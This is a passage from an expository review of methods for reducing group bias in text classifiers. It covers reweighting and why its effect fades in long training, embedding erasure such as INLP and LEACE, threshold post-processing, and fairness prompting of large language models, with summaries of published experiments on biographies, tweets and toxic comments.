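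| The people mentioned | Muslims, in an online comment about Islam | Usually, because a program can search for the words |

The same fairness measure means something different in each row. For authors, the equal opportunity gap compares how often the classifier finds true cases among, say, male and female writers. But researchers often have to infer the author's group. In the tweets that Han and colleagues used, the "race" label depends on whether the language resembles African American English or Standard American English. The gap therefore compares dialects, and a Black author who tweets in Standard American English counts as white.

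In a clinical note, the group attribute, such as sex, describes the patient, but someone else wrote the text. The same doctor may have written the note and made the diagnosis used as the label. If that doctor overlooks depression in men, it will be missing from both their notes and their labels, and a classifier that predicts no depression will appear to be correct.

A comment may mention several groups of people, such as women and Muslims, or none. Researchers often simplify these overlapping groups. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) uses a large collection of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, and merges eight categories, such as "female", "black" and "Muslim", into one. This leaves two groups, comments that mention any of these identities and comments that mention none, so a gap between them can't show whether a classifier performs worse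 on comments about Muslims than on comments about Christians.

The choice of group can also change the size of a gap. Suppose that Muslims wrote 500 of 1,000 harmless comments, and that 200 of their comments and 100 of the others mention Islam. Suppose also that a classifier wrongly flags 30% of the comments that mention Islam and 5% of the rest. The FPRs differ by 25 percentage points between comments that mention Islam and those that don't, but by only 5 points between comments by Muslims (15%) and comments by everyone else (10%). The equal opportunity gap would miss the problem under either definition, because it is calculated only from toxic comments.

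### Why a large network can ignore the weights

Kamiran and Calders's reweighting formula uses only the group and the label, so it applies unchanged to text. If the hypothetical depression screen used interviews instead of questionnaires, each depressed man would still have a weight of 1.6. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) cites their method for the weights it uses to fine-tune three families of language models. It is less certain that such weights change the finished classifier.

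In a table with few features, some depressed and healthy people give identical answers, so any classifier must get some of them wrong. The weights determine which errors count more. This trade-off rarely arises with a language model, because almost every text is unique and a network with 100 million adjustable numbers can learn the recorded label of each one, even when the label is false. Data that a classifier can divide without error are called separable.

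Training continues after the last error has gone, because the loss on a correct answer is never quite zero. The network can always reduce it by making its scores more extreme. Suppose that it has computed a number x from each text, which is 1 for a depressed man and −1 for a healthy man, and that it flags anyone for whom ax + b is above zero. For well-classified cases, the usual logarithmic loss is very close to an exponential, so with Kamiran and Calders's weights the total is about

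1.6 × e^−(a + b) + 0.93 × e^−(a − b)

For any given a, this is lowest when b = ½ ln(1.6 / 0.93), or 0.27. The boundary between flagged and unflagged men is then at x = −0.27 / a. When a is 3, the boundary is at −0.09, so the weights have made it slightly easier to flag a man. But a larger a always reduces the loss, so training keeps raising it. When a reaches 30, the boundary is at −0.009. As a grows, the boundary approaches zero, halfway between the two men, where it would be without weights.

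The same happens with many cases and many numbers. The boundary approaches the largest-margin solution, which stays as far as possible from the nearest training cases on either side, so only the positions of those cases matter. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving a case a weight of three is the same as including it three times, and extra copies in the same place don't move the boundary.

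Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed that this happens in practice. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, and gave one of the two answers much more weight than the other. The weights strongly affected how many pairs the model labelled as equivalent early in training, but the effect later disappeared. In a similar experiment with images, it disappeared even when 5% of the training labels were wrong. Byrd and Lipton weighted by label alone, but the argument also applies to weights for each combination of group and label.

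Later theory explains both the effect and its slowness. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that training a linear classifier on separable data leads to the same boundary whatever the weights, but that the remaining distance to that boundary shrinks only with the logarithm of training time. In the example, raising a from 5 to 10 would take about 150 times as many steps. They also proved that the weights do determine the solution when the data are not separable, which is why reweighting works on ordinary tables.

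This slowness makes reweighting more useful for text than the theory first suggests. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, while Byrd and Lipton's most heavily weighted models needed more than 100 to settle. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) also found extremely slow convergence when they trained a final layer on two text and two image datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore probably stops while the weights still have some effect. The size of that effect is hard to predict because it depends on when training stops, which the formula for the weights doesn't take into account.

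Exponentiated gradient also works through weights, so it has the same weakness.

### How to make the weights count

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without loss weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their mathematical model, training reaches the same end state with or without weights, so weights help only by changing what the network learns first.

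LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the online comments and gave more weight to toxic ones, which were rarer. With long training, accuracy in the worst-served group fell until it was no better than without the weighting. They suspect that the model memorised the few heavily weighted comments in the smallest group. Stopping training early, at a well-chosen point, seemed to prevent this, but choosing that point requires held-out texts whose groups are known.

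Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, can also help. The common L2 version adds a penalty for large adjustable numbers. In the example with two men, it would stop *a* from growing, and if *a* stayed at 3, the boundary would stay at −0.09. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation preserved some of the weights' effect, but they object that with L2 the strength of the correction depends on a setting with no obvious connection to it. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not preserve the effect, because it doesn't penalise large numbers. When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one of two equally large classes of images instead of using weights, the finished network assigned more new images to the other class. They suggest that removing examples could replace weights if the training set is large enough,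 but small clinical datasets have few texts to spare.

Another option is to keep the embeddings fixed and retrain only the last layer on new examples. With 768 numbers to adjust instead of 100 million, the classifier often can't fit every case, so weights matter again. However, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, showed that the usual weights are then too small. To equalise the error rates of two classes, the rarer one needs a weight of

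(1 − p) / p + [(1 − p) / p − 1] × δ / (2p − δ)

where p is the share of examples in the rarer class and δ is the number of values in the embedding divided by the number of examples. With 10,000 interviews, 16% of them from depressed people, and BERT's 768 values, the weight is 6.6 instead of the usual 5.25. If δ is at least 2p, no weight is large enough. For BERT, this means that the data must include more than 384 depressed people, and the invented sample has 160.

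That limit is only a rough guide, because the derivation assumes bell-shaped data and a squared loss, and the researchers tested it on images. The values in a real embedding also overlap, which lowers the requirement. But the formula balances only labels. Balancing every combination of group and label would involve even smaller numbers, such as the 40 depressed men.

Hill and colleagues found that retraining the last layer helps mainly when the new examples are better balanced between groups than the original training data. When the new examples had the same imbalance, retraining was no better than ordinary training.

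The remaining option is to change the loss so that the weights don't fade. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, multiply the margin itself by a factor that can depend on group and label. Their method needs the group only during training. If the factor is ½ for depressed men and 1 for healthy men, the loss in the example becomes

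e^−(a + b)/2 + e^−(a − b)

As a grows, the boundary settles at −1/3 instead of zero, so it stays closer to the healthy man however long training continues. But early in training, the factor acts like a weight of ½ and pushes the boundary the wrong way. Kini and colleagues therefore add another term that counteracts this at the start and has no effect at the end. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues instead replace the exponential tail of the loss with one that falls more slowly, so that ordinary weights keep their effect. They tested this method only on images.

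There is still little direct evidence on fine-tuned large language models. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), fine-tuning on data preprocessed to reduce bias gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that changing the data can still affect a large model, but the inputs were table rows, not free text.

### Repairing a text

Disparate impact removal adjusts a numeric feature so that people with the same rank in their own groups get the same value. Words have no ranks, since "refused" is neither higher nor lower than "agreed". The method still works on numbers computed from a text, such as its length or how often the author writes "I", but a classifier given only those numbers loses most of what the author said.

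The most direct substitute is to edit the words. A program can replace "he" and "she" with "they", or it can add a copy of every training text with the gendered words swapped and the label unchanged. Adding swapped copies to the invented sample would give 1,000 texts with female words and 1,000 with male words, and 160 in each set would come from depressed people. The gendered words would no longer predict depression. Edited texts stay readable, and replacing pronouns in a new text doesn't require knowing the person's group. But the note would still mention the hysterectomy, and the swapped copy would attribute it to a man. Deleting every such clue would remove medical facts that the classifier may need. Dialect is harder to edit out because no short list of words covers it. Han and colleagues considered gender swapping unsuitable for their tweets and biographies.

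Other methods change the embedding instead of the words. The closest counterpart of disparate impact removal makes the embeddings of all groups follow the same distribution. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) presents LEOPARD, which searches for dimensions to drop so that the remaining embeddings of, for example, men and women are indistinguishable. Because LEOPARD matches the joint distribution of all remaining dimensions, it avoids the weakness of repairing features one at a time. But like a complete repair of a table, it aims at demographic parity, which conflicts with accurate prediction when base rates differ between groups.

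Matching the groups separately within each label avoids this conflict. *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) trains a small add-on to a language or image model with a loss that compares three examples at a time. The loss pulls the representation of a minority-group example towards that of a majority-group example with the same label, and away from that of a contrasting example. If the match were perfect, the groups' representations would have the same distribution within each label, and every classifier that used only the representation would satisfy equalized odds. New texts need no group label, because a detector guesses from the representation whether to apply the correction. The method depends on how accurate the detector is and on whether the match between groups in the training texts also holds for new ones.

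### Erasing the group from an embedding

A narrower approach removes only the directions in the embedding that reveal the group. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It trains a linear classifier to predict sex, for example, takes the classifier's coefficients w as a direction, and removes that direction from every embedding x:

x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] × w

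INLP then trains a new classifier on the result and repeats the process, because several directions can each reveal part of the same information. Each round also removes some unrelated information. According to *Shielded Representations* (2023), every projection shrinks the embedding, so enough rounds would reduce it to zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection based on the groups' averages hides gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changes the similarities between words less.

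*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for the smallest change that hides a group from every linear classifier. It relies on the fact that a linear classifier can't reduce its loss below that of a constant guess if all groups have the same average embedding. When the group is known, the solution for two groups is

x′ = x − d × (z − p)

Here z is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, p is the share of men, and d is the men's average embedding minus the women's. Suppose that each embedding has only two numbers, that the average embedding is (2, 1) for women and (4, 1) for men, and that 40% of the people are men. Then d is (2, 0). Each woman's first number rises by 0.8 and each man's falls by 1.2, so the first number averages 2.8 in both groups. The differences among women and among men stay the same. Like disparate impact removal, this version requires knowing every new patient's group.

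The standard version of LEACE needs the group only to build the correction. For two groups, its formula simplifies to

x′ = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

where μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. If the two numbers in the example are uncorrelated, the formula sets the first one to 2.8 for everybody. Sex is hidden from linear classifiers, but so is anything else that the first number had to offer, such as differences among women.

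This can remove the information the classifier needs. Suppose the first number is 1 for depressed people and 0 for healthy people, and the other number is unrelated to both sex and depression. The first number averages 0.20 for women and 0.10 for men because depression is more common among women. LEACE would set it to 0.16 for everybody, so no classifier could detect depression from the result. The loss is smaller in a real embedding, where other numbers reveal sex more clearly, but the conflict remains whenever base rates differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts this kind of erasure with erasure within each label, which would leave the first number alone because depressed women and depressed men both have a 1. The paper also discusses SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the embedding's covariance with the label.

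LEACE can also remove too little. In the earlier questionnaire example, the two answers together identify everyone's sex, but LEACE would change nothing because both sexes have the same average on each answer. A neural network could still learn the pattern. Erasure is therefore most dependable when the embeddings are fixed and only a linear layer follows. If developers fine-tune the whole model afterwards, it may learn to represent the group again.

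### Scores from a model that answers in words

Group thresholds are in principle the easiest method to carry over to text, because they require only a score and a group for each person. A fine-tuned BERT classifier produces scores just as a logistic regression does. But as with random forests, developers have to choose the thresholds on cases outside the training data. If a network classifies every training text correctly, its TPR on those texts is 1 for both men and women, so PSTA, which uses the training data, would find no gap to correct.

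Large language models, such as those behind chatbots, answer in words, but a threshold can only be applied to a number. A developer can get a score from the probabilities that the model computes for its next word. Suppose the developer asks whether a text suggests depression, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.42 and "no" 0.18. The score is then 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18), or 0.70. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) applies fairness algorithms to such probabilities. Its method works with closed models, whose internal workings the developer can't see or change, and one version works when a new person's group is unknown.

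If the provider doesn't release probabilities, a developer can ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. This is expensive and coarse. Three answers allow only four scores:

| "Yes" answers out of three | Depressed men | Share found if the threshold is just below this score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.50 |
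| 1 | 14 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 6 | 1.00 |

To match the women's TPR of 0.75 in the invented screen, the classifier would have to find 30 of the 40 depressed men, but no fixed threshold finds exactly 30. The clinic could accept finding 20 or 34, or flag a random 10 in 14 of the men with a single "yes". More answers per man make the scores finer and less noisy. But even with ten, the share of "yes" answers for a man whose true chance of a "yes" is 30% typically misses that figure by about 14 percentage points, so he could easily be above the threshold on one day and below it on the next. Asking the model to state a probability avoids repeating the question, but the scores are still coarse if most of the answers are the same few round numbers.

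A developer can still equalise TPRs when scores are poorly calibrated, because a threshold found on labelled cases can sit anywhere on the scale. But poor calibration undermines methods that treat the scores as accurate risks, such as calibrated equalized odds and thresholds based on the costs of errors. Long training also pushes a network's scores towards 0 and 1. If most scores are above 0.999 or below 0.001, a tiny change in the threshold can move many people across it, and a threshold that fits one sample may not fit the next.

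Setting a different threshold for each group also requires knowing which group a person belongs to. A hospital usually has its patients' sex on record, but a website rarely knows its users' ethnicity. If the website guesses ethnicity from dialect, people will get different thresholds because of how they write.

### Can rebalancing reach what a model learned earlier?

Language models learn associations in pretraining that no table contains. Example weights and decision thresholds are applied to the labelled examples of one task, so they may not be able to correct what the model learned earlier.

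*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) examines whether ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT further pretrained on notes from a Boston hospital, associates certain words with patients' demographics. Soetan took 98 sentences from these notes, inserted descriptions such as "black female" before "patient", hid one word and recorded the probability the model assigned to certain candidates for the gap. The model gave "requested", "agreed" and "declined" a lower probability for Black men and women than for white men.

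Soetan then compared these results with how often each word appears in the notes about each racial group. "Requested" appears 8.5 times per 10,000 words in notes about Black patients and 4.5 times in notes about white patients, so the model's bias runs opposite to the notes. Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant differences contradict the notes in this way. Soetan concludes that most of the bias originated in the model rather than in the data, and that rebalancing the training data is unlikely to be enough.

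The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. The paper lists only 17 significant differences, not 32. Of the 16 that can be compared with its published word rates, 13 contradict the notes, but some of those rates are based on very few occurrences. All the rates for Asian patients are multiples of about 4.8 per 10,000 words, which is the rate of a single occurrence in 2,100 words. For Hispanic patients, the sample seems to be about 2,400 words. The text and the table also give different rates for "compliance", and they point in opposite directions. The difference for "refused" is better supported, with roughly 20 occurrences in 13,000 words about Black patients and 69 in 89,000 about white patients.

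Even if the association contradicted the clinical notes, it could have come from BERT's earlier training on books and Wikipedia. The audit didn't test the version of the model that existed before training on the notes. The comparison is also uneven, because the model was given the words "black female patient", while the word counts cover all notes about Black patients, whether or not they mention race.

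Soetan's audit is a good reason to test classifiers built on ClinicalBERT, but it can't show whether reweighting their training data would work, because Soetan didn't train a classifier or rebalance any data. A model that assigns a lower probability to "requested" after "black male patient" may still detect depression equally well in Black and white men, because the classifier's final layer doesn't have to use that association.

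The answer probably depends on what pretraining did to the scores. Suppose it lowered every man's score by the same amount, whether or not he was depressed. A lower threshold for men would correct this completely, and reweighting could too if the embedding revealed the person's sex. Suppose instead the model had learned little about how men describe depression, so depressed and healthy men had almost the same embeddings. No threshold could then separate them, and reweighting a final layer could do little. Fine-tuning the whole model might help, but only with enough texts from men to learn the difference. Measuring the area under the ROC curve separately for men and women before any correction helps distinguish these cases, because a uniform shift in the men's scores leaves their area unchanged, while overlapping embeddings reduce it.

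## What happened when the methods were applied to general text classifiers?

Reweighting and post-processing have narrowed gaps between groups on biographies, tweets and online comments, though less reliably than on tabular health data. Much of this research concerns classifiers that flag toxic comments. In one set of about 160,000 comments, 57.4% of those containing the word "gay" are toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. Classifiers trained on similar data rated "She makes me happy to be gay" as abusive.

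Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, corrected this using what are in effect Kamiran and Calders's weights, with the identity words in a comment as its group. A toxic comment containing "gay" would get a weight of 0.17 (0.096 / 0.574) and a harmless one a weight of 2.12 (0.904 / 0.426). Identity words can appear in many combinations, so Zhang and colleagues use a classifier to estimate the share of toxic comments for each combination instead of counting them.

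They report that on three datasets the weights reduced bias about as well as adding or altering comments did. The weighting relies on the assumptions that toxic comments about gay people are over-represented because of how the comments were selected, and that this selection depended only on the label and the identity words.

Zhang and colleagues also argue for testing on data in which identity words don't predict the label, such as sentences built from templates ("I am a boy", "I am a girl"). Base rates are then equal across groups, so equalized odds, equal precision and demographic parity no longer conflict. Real comments rarely have equal base rates, so good results on templates may not carry over to a moderation system.

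### Biographies and tweets

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues compared several ways of balancing the training data. They used 396,000 online biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. A small network learned to predict the profession from BERT's embeddings of the biographies.

For each profession, they measured the difference in TPR between men and women. They then squared the 28 differences, averaged them and took the square root, so large gaps count more than small ones. The table shows averages over five training runs:

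| What they balanced | How | Training texts | Accuracy (%) | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 257,000 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Group sizes | Weights | 257,000 | 82.3 | 15.6 |
| Group sizes | Removing texts | 237,000 | 82.1 | 15.9 |
| Groups within each profession | Weights | 257,000 | 75.7 | 13.9 |
| Groups within each profession | Removing texts | 37,000 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| All combinations of gender and profession | Weights | 257,000 | 74.7 | 7.4 |
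| All combinations of gender and profession | Removing texts | 5,000 | 66.1 | 10.9 |

Equalising group sizes did almost nothing, because the data already contained similar numbers of men and women. For the same reason, using weights to balance men and women within each profession is nearly the same as using Kamiran and Calders's formula. Weighting worked poorly, lowering accuracy by 6.6 points and the gap by only 2.1. Removing texts to reach the same balance worked much better, although it discarded 86% of the training data.

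Part of the loss in accuracy came from how Han and colleagues chose settings. For reweighting, they took the setting with the smallest gap among those that gave more than 73.7% accuracy on the development data (texts set aside for choosing settings). A higher minimum might have preserved more accuracy, probably with a larger gap.

Their second task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad. The groups were tweets in African American English and in Standard American English. The researchers deliberately biased the 100,000 training tweets so that 80% of those in African American English were happy and 80% of those in Standard American English were sad. Both groups and both labels were equally common, so most of the balancing schemes, including Kamiran and Calders's, give the same weights here, 0.625 for the common combinations of dialect and label and 2.5 for the rare ones.

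These weights cut the TPR gap from 31.0 to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%. The link between dialect and mood was artificial, so a classifier that relied less on it could make better predictions.

A gap of 21.5 points remained. When the researchers overcorrected, so that 60% of the tweets in African American English were sad, the gap fell to 11.3 points and accuracy was 74.5%. They call this experiment preliminary. They chose 60% because it gave the best test results, so the improvement may be smaller on new tweets.

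Han and colleagues also compared balancing with methods that hide the group:

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.6 | 31.0 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) | 68.5 | 33.8 | 70.5 | 6.7 |
| One adversary | 74.3 | 22.2 | 81.1 | 12.7 |
| Three adversaries | 74.5 | 18.5 | 81.1 | 12.6 |
| Balancing | 74.0 | 21.5 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
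| Separate layers for each group | 64.8 | 65.2 | 82.4 | 19.2 |
| Separate layers and balancing | 74.9 | 13.8 | 79.4 | 9.2 |

(For balancing, the tweet results come from weights and the biography results from removing texts.)

On tweets, balancing worked about as well as training with one adversary and needed far less computing. Training with three adversaries took 109 times as long as ordinary training. In a later comparison, INLP and training with three adversaries did better with more careful tuning, so the table probably understates how well they work.

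The last two rows come from a network that is given each text's group and has some layers specific to each group. Without balancing, it used dialect as a shortcut, and the gap on tweets more than doubled. With balancing, it had the smallest gap on tweets of the methods in the table. This fits the theory that reweighting works best when the classifier is given the group, but a website's operators would have to know or guess each new author's dialect.

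Because the embeddings stayed fixed, these results say little about full fine-tuning, where the effect of weights can fade.

### Fine-tuning the whole model

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to detect hate speech in two collections of online comments. They compared comments that mention Black or white people, women or men, and Christians, Muslims or Jews. One correction balanced the groups in the training data, and another balanced every combination of group and label. All models trained on the same number of comments for five passes, so the corrections seem to have changed the mix of comments rather than the weight given to each one.

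The table shows the equal opportunity gap in percentage points for the first collection, Civil Comments:

| | No correction | Groups balanced | All combinations balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, race | 10.0 | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| BERT, gender | 12.0 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| RoBERTa, race | 15.5 | 9.9 | 12.9 |
| RoBERTa, gender | 2.8 | 4.6 | 5.8 |

Balancing the groups and balancing all combinations both helped BERT with gender and RoBERTa with race, but not BERT with race or RoBERTa with gender. With religion and the second collection included, there are 12 comparisons for each correction. Balancing the groups narrowed the gap in missed hate speech in 6 of them and the gap in false alarms in 8. Balancing all combinations narrowed the gap in missed hate speech in only 3 and the gap in false alarms in 7. Accuracy usually changed by less than two points.

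These counts are close to what chance would produce if the corrections had no effect. Some test sets are also small. The second collection has only about 200 test comments for each religion, and most are harmless, so the gap depends on a handful of toxic comments.

A method designed for text looked more promising in one test. Wang and colleagues measured how much each word contributed to BERT's prediction and added a training penalty when identity words contributed a lot. In the version that best balanced accuracy with the racial gap in missed hate speech, the gap fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. But the version they selected for its false alarms had a wider racial gap in false alarms than the ordinarily trained model, 3.3 points compared with 1.0.

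### Adjusting the scores of a finished model

In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) applied two post-processing methods from work on tabular data to 14 language models with 12 million to 400 million parameters. They believed they were the first to use post-processing on language tasks. Fine-tuning the largest models took up to 24 hours, while post-processing took seconds or minutes on a laptop.

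They grouped comments by topic rather than grouping people, comparing comments that mention any religion with comments that mention none, and did the same for race and for gender (including sexual orientation). They measured the larger of the differences in TPR and FPR between the two groups, which can be called the equalized odds gap.

One of the methods, the Fair Score Transformer, changes the scores so that toxic comments have nearly the same average score in both groups, and so do harmless comments. The developer chooses how large a difference to allow and then sets one threshold for all comments. For BERT on a collection of about two million comments from the company Jigsaw, the gaps changed as follows:

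| Comments that mention | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any religion | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Christians | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Muslims | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Jews | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Any race | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Black people | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| White people | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Gender or sexual orientation | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Women | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Men | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| LGBT people | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The method more than halved the gap for religion with little loss of accuracy, but hardly changed the gap for race. It also halved the overall gap for gender and sexual orientation but did not improve results for comments about LGBT people, so a correction for a broad topic can fail to help the people who most need it.

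The other method was a version of Hardt and colleagues' correction for equalized odds that uses only the flags and changes some of them at random. It narrowed the gaps on both datasets but made the classifiers less accurate. On HateXplain, a set of about 19,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, balanced accuracy sometimes fell by more than six points. Using the scores would probably have avoided some of this loss.

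Baldini and colleagues also tried changing the threshold alone. This helped in some cases on the Jigsaw comments but not on HateXplain. They moved a single threshold for all comments, so this experiment did not test a separate threshold for each group, the method that did well on tabular health data.

The Fair Score Transformer was less reliable on HateXplain too. Some improvements on the development data disappeared on the test data, probably because the development data include only 481 posts about religion.

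### How much of a gap is luck?

A number called the random seed determines the random choices in fine-tuning, such as the initial values of the last layer and the order of the training texts. Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned each model with 11 seeds and found that fairness could change a great deal while accuracy stayed almost the same. On HateXplain, the balanced accuracy of DeBERTa-large stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but its equalized odds gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

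Retraining with a different seed could therefore reduce the measured bias by almost two thirds on its own. On the much larger Jigsaw dataset, the gaps varied by up to about 0.05 between seeds. The improvement of 0.10 for religion is larger than this variation, but the improvement of 0.01 for race is much smaller. The mixed results for hate speech also need repeating with several seeds before anyone can attribute them to the balancing.

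On the Jigsaw comments, more data kept shrinking the gap after accuracy had stopped improving. Model size made little difference on either dataset. Choosing among models trained with different random seeds is an easy way to reduce the gap, as long as the developer checks the chosen model on texts that weren't used to choose it.

### Large language models as classifiers

The experiments with fixed embeddings and small fine-tuned models are now partly outdated, because developers can prompt a large language model to classify a comment as toxic or not. The question is whether the older debiasing methods still work on such models, or whether including an instruction to be fair in the prompt is enough.

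*Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), by researchers at Google, tested this on PaLM 2, which Google has since replaced. The study compared two classifiers on comments from the Civil Comments collection. One used the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no", and the other was a logistic regression trained on the model's embeddings.

The study calls equal false positive rates "equal opportunity" because the harm here is the removal of a harmless comment. Without correction, the first classifier flagged harmless comments about Muslims 1.89 times as often as those about Christians, and harmless comments about Jews 1.48 times as often. The trained classifier was more accurate, but its ratios were larger, at 2.24 and 1.71.

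The researchers tried three corrections:

- **Prompting** added a request such as "Please be as fair as possible when making a decision", in one version naming the group concerned.
- **In-processing** added a penalty when harmless comments about different groups received different distributions of scores.
- **Post-processing** trained a small second model with the same kind of penalty and combined its predictions with the original ones. It doesn't need to know the group of a new comment.

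Prompting did worst. The false positive rates for comments about Muslims and Jews remained about 40% higher than for comments about Christians, and the prompts that reduced these disparities also made the classifier less accurate. Post-processing narrowed the gaps without a severe loss of accuracy. In-processing, which the researchers could apply only to the trained classifier, generally did better still. A correction trained on a small version of PaLM 2 also helped a larger version, though it reduced accuracy more.

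A year later, Wang and colleagues got better results with prompts. They told three small open models from the Llama and Qwen families not to rely on stereotypes or biases about race, gender or religion. This narrowed the gap in false alarms between groups in 15 of 18 comparisons and made the models more accurate, but it widened the gap in missed hate speech in 11 of the 18. In one case, Llama's accuracy on comments about religion rose from 65% to 87%. The measure of the difference in false alarms between religions fell from 31.9 to 4.0, but the same measure for missed hate speech rose from 8.3 to 36.4.

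The most likely explanation is that the instruction made the models flag fewer comments of every kind. This reduces false alarms, which limits how much groups can differ in them, but the models also miss more real hate speech, by amounts that vary by religion. Raising the flagging threshold for all groups would have a similar effect.

This could also explain why the two studies disagree. The Google researchers chose a threshold on separate data, which would cancel out a general shift in the scores, while Wang and colleagues used the models' yes-or-no answers directly. If this explanation is right, fairness prompts mostly change how readily a model flags comments, and a developer who can see the scores can make that change more precisely by adjusting the threshold.

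Newer work also tries to correct models that developers can't retrain. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (August 2025) applies post-processing to closed models and includes experiments with GPT-4o. *When to Invoke* (2026) argues that adjusting outputs afterwards generally can't address unfairness that arises while the model is judging a particular comment. It instead proposes FairToT, a method for toxicity ratings that identifies comments with a high risk of unfair treatment and prompts the model to assess them again. FairToT needs neither retraining nor access to the model's internals, but each second assessment takes extra time and computing.

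### Table rows written as sentences

Text classifiers differ from tabular ones in both the model and the data. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, published in April 2026, changes the model but keeps the familiar tabular datasets on income, reoffending and credit card debt, rewriting each record as a string of statements such as "age is 39". It compares eight established debiasing methods on ordinary classifiers with eight prompting methods on GPT-4o-mini, most of which include 16 labelled examples in the prompt.

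The established methods did better, with equal opportunity gaps that were on average 60% smaller and accuracy that was 11% higher. The largest equal opportunity gap, 0.78 by race, came from asking GPT-4o-mini to predict reoffending without any examples. Ordinary classifiers without correction had a gap of 0.24. Using stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not change the overall result on the income data.

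Earlier studies reported better results for language models, partly because, according to the paper, they used artificial test sets in which every combination of group and label was equally common. With a natural mix of income records, the gap in the share of favourable predictions more than doubled, which makes sense because that gap depends on base rates. The equal opportunity gap also rose by about half on average. This is harder to explain, since a true positive rate doesn't depend on how many people of each kind are in the test set.

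Chance is a plausible cause. The test sets had 512 records, and a natural sample of that size contains only about 20 high-earning women and even fewer high earners from racial minorities. A balanced sample contains 128 of each. Because the study measures only the size of each gap, not its direction, random errors in small groups make the average gap look larger. A natural test set gives a more realistic picture of demographic parity, but it has to be much bigger to measure equal opportunity.

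Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini and the open model Qwen2.5-7B on all the training records worked better than showing them examples. Correcting the records before fine-tuning reduced the gaps by about another 40%, while accuracy fell by about 2%. The language models still had no statistically significant advantage in fairness over ordinary classifiers, so there is little reason to replace an ordinary classifier with a language model to reduce bias on a health table.

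### No test of disparate impact removal on text

None of these experiments applied disparate impact removal to text. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* mentions the method, by Feldman and colleagues, only as earlier work. The nearest evidence comes from LTDD, one of the corrections in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, which uses linear regression to find and remove the part of each feature associated with the protected attribute.

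LTDD worked tolerably on ordinary classifiers but badly on language models. When the task was to predict income and the protected attribute was sex, balanced accuracy fell only from 0.77 to 0.76 for ordinary classifiers, but from 0.79 to 0.57 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's difference between men's and women's shares of favourable predictions fell from 0.17 to 0.02, but its equal opportunity gap rose slightly. When the task was to predict credit and the protected attribute was age, Qwen's equal opportunity gap was almost zero, but its balanced accuracy fell to 0.505, hardly better than guessing.

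Some of the 40% reduction in gaps therefore came from models that could barely distinguish one person from another. They may have performed this poorly because a language model already associates words such as "age" with ordinary values, so altered numbers harm its predictions more than those of a classifier that receives only columns of data.

Wang and colleagues tested the closest equivalent for free text, which is to add copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped. They then measured how much replacing the identity words in a comment changed the model's prediction. For BERT and race, the average change fell from 3.2 to 0.5 percentage points. It also fell for every other attribute, dataset and fine-tuned model they tried.

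Yet the racial gap in the share of hate speech that BERT missed rose from 10.0 to 18.5 percentage points. Real comments about Black and white people differ in much more than the identity words, including topic, dialect and type of insult, and swapping the words leaves those differences in place.

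## What has been tested on clinical notes and interviews?

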